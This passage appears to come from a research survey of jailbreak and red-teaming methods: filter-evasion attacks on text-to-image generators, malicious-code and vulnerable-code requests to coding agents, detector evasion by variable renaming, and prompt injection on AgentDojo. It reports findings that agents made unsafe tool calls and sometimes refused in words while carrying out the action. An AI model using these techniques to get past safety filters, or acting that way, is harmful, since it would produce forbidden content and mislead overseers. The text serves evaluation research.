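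That comparison assumes access to the new model's gradients, which outsiders don't have for a closed model, but they can still run some kind of search. *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization* (2026) optimises pictures without gradients, though its transfer tests use only older open models. *PolyJailbreak* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) searches over combinations of text and picture tricks instead of pixel noise, adjusting them to each target's responses. It reports success rates above 95% on commercial models including GPT-4o. This shows that when a picture optimised on another model fails, the failure is weak evidence that the target is safe. It doesn't show that an optimised picture for GPT-4o exists, because the method isn't gradient descent on pixels.

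A developer has the model's weights and can run the gradient search on it directly, so images optimised against other models are a poor substitute for that test. If a company lightly fine-tunes a public vision-language model and keeps the result private, attackers can use the public model as a close surrogate. Even the 2024 images transferred between closely related models.

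## Text-to-image generators and their safety filters

A text-to-image generator turns a written prompt into a picture. The attacker searches over text, as with a chatbot, but wants a forbidden picture instead of a forbidden reply. Commercial services usually put filters around the generator, so a prompt may pass through four parts:

1. A prompt filter checks the text. It may be a list of banned words, a small classifier or a language model.
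2. A text encoder turns the prompt into embeddings. Many generators use CLIP, a pair of encoders that give similar embeddings to a picture and a text that describes it.
3. The image generator, usually a diffusion model, starts from random noise and removes it step by step, guided by those embeddings.
4. An image filter checks the finished picture.

Some developers instead change the generator, or rewrite the prompt, so that a forbidden request produces a harmless picture. These defences don't block the prompt, so getting a picture back doesn't mean the attack has succeeded. For three such defences, *Fuzz-Testing Meets LLM-Based Agents* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2024) therefore changed its attack's stopping rule so that the search continued until the picture contained harmful content.

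### Two goals in one search

Suppose a service forbids pictures of cats, and a user wants one of a cat asleep on a sofa. The outcomes below are invented, but Dong and colleagues did run some of their tests against a filter that blocks dogs and cats, which let them avoid generating harmful images in those tests.

| Prompt | Prompt filter | Picture | Image filter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cat asleep on a sofa | Blocks | – | – | Failure |
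| A small animal asleep on a sofa | Passes | A hamster | Passes | Failure |
| A whiskered pet that purrs, asleep on a sofa | Passes | A cat | Blocks | Failure |
| The same pet, curled up and seen from behind | Passes | A cat's back | Passes | Success |

The second prompt gets past both filters and still fails, because the picture is wrong.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Optimization and Safety Indicator Injection for Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models*, write the task as a constrained search. Let p₀ be the blocked prompt, p the attacker's new prompt and G(p) the resulting picture. The prompt filter F and the image filter H each return 1 to block and 0 to pass. The attacker tries to

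maximise sim(p₀, G(p)) subject to F(p) = 0 and H(G(p)) = 0

where sim is the cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the original prompt and the new picture. Many attacks settle for a threshold, often 0.26, and stop once a picture exceeds it. For comparison, unaltered prompts averaged 0.288 on the generator FLUX.1-schnell. The score is a fair but imperfect guide: when Chen and colleagues sorted 200 pictures into three levels of similarity, people chose the same level for 164 of them.

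When GCG attacks a chatbot, it minimises a single loss, and the prompt keeps its meaning because the request stays in it word for word. An attacker targeting an image generator often has to remove the words that define the picture, and the generator will produce an image for almost any text, including nonsense. This difference is one of degree. A chat service with separate filters poses a similar problem, and TAP checks for off-topic prompts because chat attacks can also drift from the original request.

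Dong and colleagues measured how much harder the second goal made their attack by varying the required similarity on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its built-in filter.

| Required similarity | Share of prompts that succeeded | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 | 100% | 4.1 |
| 0.26 | 100% | 7.0 |
| 0.28 | 95% | 11.8 |
| 0.30 | 91% | 23.2 |

An attack can evade a safety filter while preserving a prompt's meaning because the filter and the generator's encoder process the same words differently. *Mind the Gap* (Li, Wang and Wang, 2026) gives two examples. Some filters discard a word they don't recognise, while CLIP breaks it into fragments that still carry some of its meaning. A language-model filter takes account of negation, which CLIP largely ignores. The paper's attack searches for changes that lower the risk score of two surrogate filters while keeping the CLIP embedding close to the original.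 Once the risk falls below a set level, the search stops rewarding further reductions, because they would only take the prompt further from its original meaning.

### Swapping words and matching embeddings

*SneakyPrompt* (2023) was one of the first automated attacks on text-to-image generators. It used reinforcement learning, guided by the service's responses, to replace sensitive words with meaningless ones. It kept the word swapping of earlier attacks on text classifiers but added a reward for producing the intended picture. The earlier attacks perform poorly on image generators without that addition. *TokenProber* (2025) tested two of them, PWWS and TextFooler, and found bypass rates of 0% to 10% on one set of prompts, while its own image-specific attack reached 28% to 91%.

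Another group of attacks searches for a prompt whose embedding is close to the forbidden prompt's. MMA-Diffusion uses token gradients, as GCG does, but optimizes for this similarity instead of a specific reply. Ring-A-Bell optimizes for a similar objective with an evolutionary search. Both rely on a surrogate encoder because they don't query the target model.

Li and colleagues measured how well MMA-Diffusion prompts transfer when the encoder changes. They prepared the prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and sent them unchanged to three generators behind the same prompt filter, which passed 32% of the prompts each time. With four pictures per prompt, 31% of all prompts produced an unsafe picture on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 16% on Stable Diffusion XL and 13% on Stable Diffusion 3.5.

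On OpenAI's GPT-image-2, every MMA-Diffusion prompt passed moderation, but with one picture per prompt, one image detector found no unsafe pictures and another found them for 13% of prompts. Li and colleagues' own attack passed moderation 93% of the time, and each detector found unsafe pictures for 22% of its prompts. The sample was small (the percentages fit a set of 45 prompts). The MMA-Diffusion result shows that the prompts transferred poorly, which doesn't necessarily mean the method would.

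Matched prompts also tend to be unreadable, which can itself trigger a filter. In *Jailbreaking Safeguarded Text-to-Image Models via Large Language Models*, Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found that 10% of one set of unsafe prompts passed a text classifier in their original form, but none passed after MMA-Diffusion or Ring-A-Bell altered them.

### Attacks that borrow from chat jailbreaks

Later attacks use a language model to write readable prompts. *Groot* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) appears to describe an early version of a method now called TREANT. Like TAP, Groot has a language model revise prompts after each failure and organises the work as a tree, but its branches are the objects, attributes and relationships in one scene rather than competing attempts. Groot breaks a blocked element into less sensitive parts and adds harmless material to distract the image filter. On DALL·E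 3, it also uses the error message to tell which filter blocked the attempt.

Groot succeeded on 94% of prompts across DALL·E 3, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion XL, compared with 25% for SneakyPrompt. Most of that lead comes from topics such as spam and political content, where SneakyPrompt scored close to zero. On sexual content, the main subject of SneakyPrompt's own test prompts, Groot led by only 67% to SneakyPrompt's 57%.

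Dong and colleagues' method, first called Atlas and now JailFuzzer, adapts fuzzing, which tests software with many altered inputs. It keeps a pool of prompts, mutates them and tests the results. Two model-driven agents replace the usual random mutation and simple checks. One uses each picture and earlier successes to rewrite the prompt. The other predicts which rewrite is most likely to work, so the attack sends fewer prompts to the target. Because the vision-language model judged similarity inconsistently, the method uses a fixed CLIP threshold to determine whether the picture matches.

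JailFuzzer's successful prompts were only partly reusable. When Dong and colleagues changed the generator's random seed, prompts that had beaten a text filter worked every time because the text was the same. Prompts that had beaten an image filter worked only about half to two-thirds of the time, because each new seed produced a new image that had to pass the filter.

PromptTune, by Jiang and colleagues, adapts AdvPrompter, a chat attack that fine-tunes a language model to write jailbreaks. Both train an attacker that can write a new attack in one attempt. PromptTune scores its training examples using the CLIP similarity between the original prompt and the generated picture, instead of the chatbot's reply. It also switches to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse prompts rather than imitating only the better ones.

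### Chat attacks and image attacks on the same generator

Three studies compare the two kinds of attack directly. In one, Dong and colleagues ran LLM-Fuzzer, which was built for chat models, on Stable Diffusion 1.4. It succeeded on 58% of prompts against a keyword filter and 51% against a text classifier, while JailFuzzer reached 100% and 88%. LLM-Fuzzer normally starts from ready-made jailbreak templates, which have no counterpart for image generators. Without them, its success rate on the chat model GPT-3.5 fell from 96% to 52%, about the same as on the image generator, so the missing templates seem to explain much of its weaker performance there.

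Jiang and colleagues tested AdvPrompter's training method on the generator SDXL-Turbo. The table shows the share of prompts that passed a text classifier in each of three sets of 100 prompts.

| Attack | NSFW-56k | Civitai | ShortPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without fine-tuning | 24% | 29% | 23% |
| Fine-tuned with AdvPrompter's method | 13% | 17% | 32% |
| PromptTune with DPO | 71% | 70% | 83% |
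| SneakyPrompt | 51% | 46% | 88% |
| SneakyPrompt starting from PromptTune's prompts | 96% | 96% | 98% |

The chat method transferred poorly, and on two of the three sets it did worse than no fine-tuning. But learning from pairs, the change that helped, isn't specific to images and might improve the chat attack as well. The rates also cover only prompts that passed the filter, so they don't measure how often prompts get past it, which is half of the attacker's objective.

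*Reading Between the Pixels* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) has the most recent comparison, covering seven generators, including GPT Image 1.5, Google's Banana Pro and Seedream 4.5. The attacker wants to get harmful text, such as instructions on a classroom whiteboard, into an innocent-looking picture. The success rates are averages over the seven generators and two sets of requests.

| Attack | Built for | Success |
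|---|---|---|
| Plain request | – | 27% |
| SneakyPrompt | Harmful scenes | 29% |
| DACA | Harmful scenes | 30% |
| MultiLingual | Chat models | 30% |
| JailBroken | Chat models | 35% |
| ReNeLLM | Chat models | 35% |
| ETCH | Harmful text in pictures | 66% |

The chat attacks did at least as well as the older image attacks, probably because the harm here is written text. None of the five older methods was much better than asking directly. ETCH, the attack that Ying and colleagues designed for this goal, writes the cover story, the scene and the instructions for the lettering separately. A vision-language model then uses the picture to identify which part to revise. Without the lettering step, success on Banana Pro fell from 68% to 22%. A generic attack would not include such a step, because a chatbot's reply is always legible.

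None of these three studies ran PAIR or TAP. The closest equivalent is OptJail, which Chen and colleagues present as an image version of the approach behind GCG and PAIR. As in PAIR, a language model rewrites the prompt after each failure. The prompt filter's response and the CLIP score replace PAIR's judge. OptJail also searches for a small safety logo that makes the image filter more likely to pass the picture, which has no counterpart in PAIR.

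### Prompts written by hand

An attacker who doesn't need one exact picture may not need optimisation. In *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) disguised prompts in five simple ways, such as presenting the subject as art or educational material. The most successful disguise described a person as a statue made of some harmless material. On Stable Diffusion, with four pictures per prompt, it succeeded 71.5% of the time. Among optimised attacks, PLA did best at 86.6%, while SneakyPrompt reached 37.9%.

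The five disguises also succeeded in 49% to 74% of 150 attempts on each of Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen. A tester can therefore start looking for obvious holes in a filter by spending a few hours writing prompts. Mustafa and colleagues did not score whether the pictures matched the original requests, so these results don't show that hand-written prompts can produce any picture an attacker wants. For example, a picture of a marble statue may set off a nudity detector when the attacker wanted a realistic picture of a particular person. In the terms of the constrained search, the disguises get past the filters partly by relaxing the similarity requirement.

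How much optimisation adds depends on the target. ETCH's first prompt, written without feedback from the target, succeeded 52% of the time on Banana Pro and 59% on Qwen-Image. Two rounds of revision raised these rates to 68% and 71%, so most of the success came from the structure of the first prompt. Search mattered much more for OptJail. With a single fixed instruction to its language model, 29.5% of prompts got past ShieldLM, a language-model filter, compared with 99% with the full feedback loop.

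### When a language model checks or rewrites the prompt

Language-model filters are much harder to bypass with attacks that only swap words. Chen and colleagues measured how often prompts from three attacks passed different text filters.

| Text filter | SneakyPrompt | JailFuzzer | OptJail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 97% | 81% | 99% |
| Small text classifier | 15% | 12% | 31% |
| ShieldLM-7B | 9% | 74% | 99% |
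| DeepSeek-V3 | 11% | 83% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36% | 96% | 97% |

SneakyPrompt changes individual words, but a language model used as a prompt filter can still infer the intent from the rest of the description. JailFuzzer and OptJail rewrite the whole description. Attacking this kind of filter is more like attacking a chat model, and methods that use meaningful text to persuade the model transfer better than methods that search for unusual tokens.

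The small classifier blocked 69% of harmless literary or indirect descriptions, which may help explain why it looks like the strongest defence in the table. A filter can score well against every attack by rejecting most of what it receives.

OptJail's 99% is also not an end-to-end success rate. Only 75.5% of its pictures passed the strongest image filter, so its overall success rate could be no higher than that. Chen and colleagues report identical text-filter rates for prompts moved unchanged from ShieldLM and for prompts optimised anew against each filter, which makes it hard to tell input transfer from method transfer in their results.

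A language-model filter can also help the attacker. OptJail feeds the filter's stated reason for rejecting a prompt into the next rewrite, and that reason is far more informative than a block notice. A service that withholds the reason would probably be harder to attack this way.

DALL·E 3 also rewrites the user's prompt before drawing it, so the generator may never receive the tokens the attacker chose. A rewrite seems likely to drop nonsense words but keep a described scene, which would again favour attacks that work through meaning. Dong and colleagues added a request to use the prompt as written, and JailFuzzer succeeded on about 80% of prompts. They didn't compare results with and without rewriting, so the effect of rewriting remains unmeasured.

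Papers on new attacks still often use older attacks as baselines. *CollageAttack* (September 2026) compares its method with SneakyPrompt, JailFuzzer and PGJ, which replaces sensitive phrases with visually similar ones. A large lead over SneakyPrompt is weak evidence of how well an attack works against a generator guarded by a language model, since SneakyPrompt does badly there anyway.

Ying and colleagues also built a defence against their attack, using Gemini 3 Flash to judge the intent behind each prompt. This filter caught 78 of 100 ordinary harmful prompts but only 64 of 100 ETCH prompts, and it wrongly blocked 4 of 200 harmless ones. An attacker who could keep revising prompts against it would presumably get more through.

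## Harmful requests to agents and code models

An attacker who targets an agent or a code model can still be the user, as in a chat jailbreak, but the harm is an action or a program instead of a reply. A user might ask a finance assistant to send money without the required approval, or ask a coding agent to write spyware. Developers train chat models to refuse such requests, so a tester needs to know whether the refusals, as well as the attack method, carry over to agents and code models. These two questions are easy to confuse, because almost any method will seem to work on a target that rarely refuses.

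### Refusing in chat and acting with tools

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested whether refusals in chat carry over to agents with tools. They wrote 384 matched sets of harmful prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law. Each set had a chat version, a version for an agent with tools, and a version of the agent prompt with added jailbreak-style pressure. The tools could, for example, start a wire transfer or change a student's grade. A program checked every tool call against 20 forbidden actions, such as filling in an approval field with an instruction to skip approval.

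The five open models refused 44% to 76% of the chat versions of the requests. With tools and no added pressure, they made unsafe tool calls on 11% to 54% of all requests and 10% to 52% of those they had refused in chat. The last column of the table is calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call, if refused in chat | Unsafe call, if not refused in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
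| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

The third column would be all zeros if refusals carried over completely, and the last two columns would be about equal if they didn't carry over at all. Llama made unsafe calls about half as often on the requests it had refused in chat, but Qwen made them only about a sixth less often.

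A model can also have a low rate of unsafe calls because it seldom uses its tools. Command R called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It called a tool on only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

Among requests refused in chat, jailbreak-style pressure raised the rate of unsafe calls from 52% to 66% on Qwen and from 29% to 35% on Mistral, but didn't raise it on the other three models. A system prompt with explicit safety reminders had a larger effect, cutting the rate from 25% to 3% on Gemma and from 63% to 39% on Qwen compared with a neutral prompt.

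The tool versions named the tools to use, so they differed from the chat versions in wording as well as in the tools available. The study therefore can't show that access to tools itself weakened the refusals.

Earlier research had found that refusal in chat models depends largely on one direction in their internal activations. Gupta and colleagues also measured activity along this direction in the five models. It was weaker in four of them when tools were available, and in all five, weaker activity was associated with more unsafe calls. Restoring the activity to its chat level eliminated 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma, mostly because the models made no call at all. Of the remaining calls, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The direction seems to affect whether a model makes a call much more than whether the call is safe.

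### The same model inside a coding agent

Saha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Code*, sent seven models explicit requests for malicious programs, first directly and then through OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. They used no jailbreak or search. Attack success rates were higher through the agent for six of the seven models, rising from 11% to 26% for Qwen3-235B, for example, and from 35% to 73% for Llama 3 8B.

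The paper reports an average increase of 1.6 times, but this is the average of the seven ratios, which gives a lot of weight to models that started with low rates. The average success rate rose from 31% to 45%, or about 1.4 times.

In the logs, a model would refuse at first, and the agent software, OpenHands, would then send it a standard message telling it to continue. The model would start planning, describe the program as educational, and build it over the following steps. Part of the increase may therefore come from giving the model another chance to comply. The comparison doesn't show how much of the increase a chat user could get by replying to a refusal with the same message.

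By contrast, GPT-4.1's rate fell from 34% to 15%. It agreed to help in about 35% of cases but often asked a clarifying question first, and the automated test had no one to answer it. The lower rate is therefore weak evidence about its safety with a real user.

BrowserART, an earlier study of browser agents, found that models which refuse harmful requests in chat could be jailbroken when they operated a browser. The gap in refusals can be much larger than in either study of tools and coding agents. *Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested four models in GitHub Copilot. The models gave harmful answers to 8 of 816 direct requests, but to all 816 when the same requests were part of a longer coding task.

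### When plain requests already work

If plain requests succeed 90% of the time and a jailbreak method succeeds 92% of the time, the method has added only two points, even though the 92% alone would suggest that it transfers very well. To measure what a search contributes, a tester has to send the plain request too, ideally as many times as the search queries the target.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) report enough baselines in *RedEvoAgent* to show the problem. RedEvoAgent is an attacker agent that picks from seven jailbreak tools, sends the result to the target, and uses the response to choose its next step. It can take up to 20 steps. The tools include GCG, FlipAttack, which disguises a request by flipping its characters, and RolePlay, which has a language model rewrite the request as a role play. The researchers ran three models inside two coding tools, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

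The tasks came from two older benchmarks, Agent Security Bench (ASB) and AgentHarm, which tests multi-step malicious tasks. The ASB figures below are the share of tasks in which the attack succeeded. The AgentHarm figures are average scores out of 100, with partial credit for completing part of a task.

| Tasks | Model and agent software | Plain request | GCG | FlipAttack | RolePlay | RedEvoAgent |
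|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASB | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Codex | 97 | 92 | 95 | 94 | 100 |
| ASB | Qwen3.5-35B, Claude Code | 83 | 82 | 84 | 85 | 87 |
| ASB | MiniMax-M2.5, Claude Code | 73 | 64 | 92 | 68 | 93 |
| AgentHarm | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Claude Code | 48 | 37 | 68 | 44 | 74 |
| AgentHarm | MiniMax-M2.5, Claude Code | 9 | 8 | 19 | 9 | 21 |

The GCG suffixes did worse than the plain request in every row, including DeepSeek in Codex, where GCG reached 92%. The odd text may have made the models more likely to refuse. The researchers had optimised the suffixes on Qwen2.5-7B as a surrogate, so the results show only a failure of input transfer.

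FlipAttack raised the ASB success rate on MiniMax from 73% to 92%. It could achieve much less on AgentHarm, where MiniMax explicitly refused 85% of the plain requests. The same method on the same model and software can therefore look nearly perfect or quite weak, depending on how readily the model refuses the test tasks.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that different pairings of model and agent software resist different tools, and no tool succeeds against all of them. The table supports this, though FlipAttack was the strongest of the three tools in most pairings. RolePlay beat it by one point on Qwen in Claude Code, and all three did worse than asking directly on DeepSeek in Codex.

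RedEvoAgent's lead over the plain request also doesn't cleanly measure its skill, because the researchers sent the plain request only once. A fairer comparison is with the same attacker agent, using the same tools and number of steps, but without the short guide that RedEvoAgent writes from its earlier attempts. The guide records which tools worked and when to switch. On AgentHarm with DeepSeek in Claude Code, the agent scored 74 with the guide and 34 without it. The plain request scored 48, so access to more tools didn't help by itself.

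The guide also transferred between agent programs. A guide written for MiniMax in Claude Code raised the success rate on MiniMax in Codex from 81% to 91%, close to the 93% from a guide written for Codex. The knowledge that transferred was about which methods to try, and the underlying model stayed the same.

An attacker built for one kind of agent may transfer less well to other kinds. RedCodeAgent, designed for code agents, scored 38 on AgentHarm with DeepSeek in Claude Code, 10 points below the plain request. On MiniMax it scored 21, about the same as RedEvoAgent.

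### Persuasion that backfires

Some chat jailbreaks claim that the user has permission for a dangerous request. *LITMUS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested two such claims on agents with access to a real Ubuntu system: that the session was an authorised security exercise, and that a developer was debugging the agent. The researchers ran each of 117 dangerous tasks three times. One task, for example, was to add an entry to the file that controls remote logins. After each run, they inspected the system to see whether the action had taken place.

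The table shows attack success rates on Hermes Agent, an open-source agent program.

| Request | DeepSeek-v3.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 75.5% | 46.7% |
| Security exercise | 84.1% | 0.6% |
| Debugging | 79.5% | 1.7% |

Claims about red-teaming or debugging slightly helped attacks against DeepSeek and almost eliminated their success against Claude. The researchers saw the same pattern on a second agent program, OpenClaw. They think Claude treats such claims as a warning sign, while DeepSeek treats them as evidence that the request is legitimate.

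Claude carried out almost half the plain requests, but a tester who tried only these two jailbreaks would have concluded that it was nearly immune. Both jailbreaks were fixed texts, whereas a search such as PAIR or TAP could drop the claim of permission after a refusal.

Many of the plain requests may have succeeded because the models didn't identify them as harmful. One test task, for example, was to stop a remote-login service, which an administrator might have a good reason to do. When the researchers told the agents on OpenClaw to state the effect of each action and judge whether it was harmful before acting, the success rate of plain requests fell from 72% to 18% on DeepSeek and from 41% to 10% on Claude. A jailbreak search designed to overcome refusals can add little when the model doesn't identify the request as harmful.

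Compliance also depended on the agent software. GPT-5.3-Codex carried out 58% of the plain requests on OpenClaw and 34% on Hermes Agent, while Qwen3.6-plus rose from 56% on OpenClaw to 76% on Hermes Agent. A tester therefore can't assume that a model's refusal rate in one agent program will hold in another.

Reading an agent's reply without checking the system can miss harmful actions. On OpenClaw, the automated judges found that agents refused in words but carried out the action in 3% to 5% of cases. Human reviewers disagreed with the judges on 4% of the replies and 2% of the actions, so some of these cases may be labelling errors.

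### Requests for malicious programs

Attacks on code models can have different goals. A user may want the model to write a malicious program, such as spyware. An attacker may want it to write ordinary software with a security flaw. Or the attacker may want to fool a model that judges whether code is safe, which requires changing the code without changing what it does.

Requests for malicious programs are the closest to chat jailbreaks, because the model has an obvious reason to refuse. *Smoke and Mirrors* (Ouyang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CodeJailbreaker, an attack for such requests that uses a fixed format instead of searching. It makes the request look like routine software maintenance and puts the malicious purpose in a commit message, the note in which a programmer describes a change.

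The researchers compared CodeJailbreaker with a plain request and with the same request inside a popular chat jailbreak template. The first three columns of figures show how often the model did not refuse, and the last shows how often CodeJailbreaker got the model to produce code that matched the malicious request.

| Model | Plain request | Chat template | CodeJailbreaker | Matching code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
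| DeepSeek-V3 | 62% | 91% | 93% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 36% | 23% | 81% | 65% |
| Qwen-plus | 34% | 85% | 91% | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53% | 48% | 82% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.0 | 73% | 97% | 93% | 82% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 50% | 12% | 45% | 19% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 37% | 10% | 68% | 51% |

The chat template helped against three of the general models and hurt against the other four models. The claims of permission in *LITMUS* had similarly mixed effects. CodeJailbreaker did better than the plain request on all five general models but slightly worse on the code-specialised CodeLlama.

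Ouyang and colleagues suggest that developers gave the code models special safety training. The models may also have limited ability, since they have only 7 and 13 billion parameters. The two code models agreed to help but left the function empty 97 times in total, compared with 16 times for the five general models. An empty function could be a deliberate safeguard or a failure to write the program, and these results can't show which.

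CodeJailbreaker's advantage over plain requests almost disappeared when the model had to fill in a missing block of an existing malicious program. Plain requests already succeeded 96% of the time on average, compared with 98% for CodeJailbreaker. The 98% success rate therefore doesn't show that the method transfers especially well to code completion, because there was hardly any refusal to overcome.

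Saha and colleagues found a similar effect with coding agents. The table shows their results for GPT-4.1 in OpenHands when the agent started with an empty folder, one unfinished malicious file, or a larger malicious project with one function missing.

| Starting point | Agreed to help | Wrote harmful code | Harmful code ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty folder | 33% | 32% | 19% |
| One unfinished file | 98% | 88% | 7% |
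| Unfinished project | 97% | 91% | 44% |

When the folder already contains code, the request resembles an ordinary completion task. But the attacker already has most of the program, so they gain less from a success than they would starting from an empty folder. The three sets also contain different programs. The first two come from the same collection of malicious requests that Ouyang and colleagues used, so the two papers are not fully independent evidence.

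The last column shows why a chat judge isn't enough for code. Across the six models in the full comparison, the agents wrote harmful code in 71% of the cases with one unfinished file, but it ran without errors in only 4%. Agents often had trouble finding and replacing the gap in the file. A tester who counted only refusals would miss this small editing problem in the agent software, and one who counted only working programs might mistake it for safety.

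The wording of the request also mattered. When Saha and colleagues described what the program should do without using words such as "flood attack", the attack success rate against GPT-4.1 rose from 15% to 49%. The increase was smaller for models that rarely refused the explicit version, such as Llama 3 8B (73% to 84%).

Another tactic from chat, spreading a request over several turns, has a counterpart in programming, where people normally build software in pieces. In *MoCHA*, Zhou, Wahed and colleagues (2025) split malicious programs into parts that look harmless separately. Their benchmark also includes single-message jailbreaks. The closed models they tested, all now old, rejected 13% to 55% of the prompts on average, and the open models 3% to 49%. The early steps may be things that many programmers ask for, so perfect rejection would mean recognising when the parts start to add up to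 something harmful, not refusing every message.

### Getting a model to write vulnerable code

A model can refuse every request for malware and still write insecure software. For example, it might write a website that opens any file a visitor names without checking that the visitor is allowed to read it. The request that led to this code can be ordinary, so there may be no refusal for a jailbreak to bypass.

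Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025), in *PurpCode*, needed both requests for help with cyberattacks and prompts that elicit vulnerable code to train a safer coding model. They could use general jailbreak methods, including the h4rm3l toolkit, with little change for the cyberattack requests. They found that these methods did not work directly for vulnerable code, because the starting prompts were long and mixed ordinary language with code, and because a search for a cooperative reply would not necessarily lead to a security flaw.

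They made three changes:

- A new objective: instead of aiming for simple agreement, the researchers wrote a separate target sentence for each prompt, in which the model offers code with a named flaw.
- A smaller search: long prompts give a search too many places to make changes. The researchers dropped the longest 10%, then chose 1,000 of the rest to cover as many types of flaw as possible.
- A better-informed attacker: they gave the model that writes the attacks descriptions of the relevant flaws and paired examples of secure and insecure code.

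The success check also changed. A language model judged the replies to requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers checked for vulnerable code with CodeGuru, a program that analyses code for known security problems. CodeGuru can miss flaws for which it has no rule, and a model can get a perfect score by writing no code. After running into this loophole in training, Liu and colleagues gave full reward only for secure code and a lower reward for a refusal.

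University teams later attacked an 8-billion-parameter PurpCode model in a competition, and the researchers ran 1,000 of those conversations on other models.

| Model | Replies that gave no help with attacks | Secure code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 92% | 57% |
| o4-mini | 96% | 54% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 44% |
| PurpCode-32B | 98% | 78% |

Every model did much better at withholding help with attacks than at writing secure code. Both columns cover the same conversations but use different checks, so the exact gaps mean little. But a good score for withholding help doesn't show that a model writes secure code. The university teams had aimed these conversations at the small PurpCode model, so new attacks aimed at Claude or o4-mini might have succeeded more often.

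Attacks on code models, like attacks on agents, need to be compared with the plain request. Without any jailbreak, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote secure code only 68% of the time and o4-mini 65% on the coding requests in CyberSecEval, a standard security benchmark. An attack that gets insecure code from one of these models a third of the time may therefore be no more effective than the plain request.

### Changing code without changing what it does

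Some models classify code as safe or unsafe. An attacker who wants to get a flawed program past such a model can't rewrite it freely, because the program must still work and keep its flaw. The attacker can, for example, rename a variable, because renaming it consistently doesn't change what the program does.

Take this short Python function, which opens a page from a website's folder:

```python
def read_page(user_path):
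    return open("pages/" + user_path).read()
```

The function never checks `user_path`, so a visitor may be able to use it to read files outside the folder. Suppose a detector gives the function a risk score from 0 to 1 and flags anything above 0.5. The scores here are invented.

| New name for `user_path` | Does the function still work? | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| No change | Yes | 0.91 |
| `page_name`, in both places | Yes | 0.66 |
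| `checked_name`, in both places | Yes | 0.43 |
| `checked_name`, in the first place only | No, the second line uses a name that no longer exists | Not tested |
| `open`, in both places | No, the new name hides Python's own `open` function | Not tested |

The name `checked_name` gets the function past the detector, although the function still checks nothing. The detector relied on a name that normally matters only to human readers.

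GCG's single-token swaps would not work here unchanged, because a variable name may consist of several tokens and appear in many places that all have to change together. The tester would need to add a step that finds every use of the variable and rejects names that would break the program. The tester could then choose among the remaining names using a gradient, a language model or random choice.

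An attacker could still put an ordinary GCG suffix in a comment, which Python ignores when it runs the program. But a detector that removes comments before analyzing the code would remove the suffix too.

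## Instructions planted in what an agent reads

An agent that summarises email has to read text from strangers. The user's request and the strangers' text reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and only special markers show where each message begins. An attacker can therefore plant an instruction in an email, and the model may follow it.

Besides adapting GCG and TAP to this problem, Hofer and colleagues measured how much several of their changes mattered.

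### The test environment

AgentDojo has 97 user tasks in four simulated settings: Workspace (email, calendar and files), Banking, Travel and Slack (team chat). Pairing them with attackers' goals gives 949 test cases. Each setting has fixed places, such as the body of an email, where the tester plants the injection among realistic text. The tester can also give the attacker's goal to the agent as an ordinary request. If the agent can't carry it out even then, a failed injection isn't evidence that the agent resisted it.

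Hofer and colleagues tested 80 pairs, combining five user tasks with four attacker goals in each setting. They ran each search four times and tried each finished injection six times. A single-task search produces a new injection for each pair. A universal search uses 18 training pairs from every setting except Travel to find one text to wrap around any attacker's goal.

### What the changes to GCG contributed

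Adapting GCG to this setting meant choosing a new phrase to force the model to output and a new place to put the optimized tokens. Hofer and colleagues compared the options on parts of the test set, with Qwen3-4B as the target. The figures are approximate.

| Choice | Success per trial | Pairs broken at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Force a sentence announcing the attacker's action | 13% | 35% |
| Force the exact tool call | 5% | 30% |
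| Put 15 tokens on each side of the goal | 14% | 35% |
| Put all 30 tokens before the goal | 8% | 20% |
| Put all 30 tokens after the goal | 3% | 10% |

The chat version of GCG puts all its tokens after the request, which was the worst position here. A tester who changed only the connectors would have kept that layout and probably greatly underestimated the method. Forcing the tool call broke nearly as many pairs at least once as the plain sentence did, so the plain sentence mainly made attacks more reliable.

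Hofer and colleagues also rejected any token swap if converting the result to text and back would change the tokens. The *Claudini* test on Meta-SecAlign did not include this check.

### Success per trial and per task pair

The table shows the share of trials in which the agent carried out the attacker's action. The GCG strings used on GPT-5 came from open models.

| Search | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
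| GCG, single-task | 23.0% | Under 1% |
| GCG, universal | 24.1% | Under 1% |
| TAP, single-task | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% |

*Learning to Inject* reports that simply stating the attacker's goal worked about 11% of the time on Qwen3-4B. It worked about 25% of the time in Slack and almost never in Workspace or Travel. Single-task TAP raised the Slack figure to about 67%, so an average over the four settings depends heavily on how many easy tasks each one contributes.

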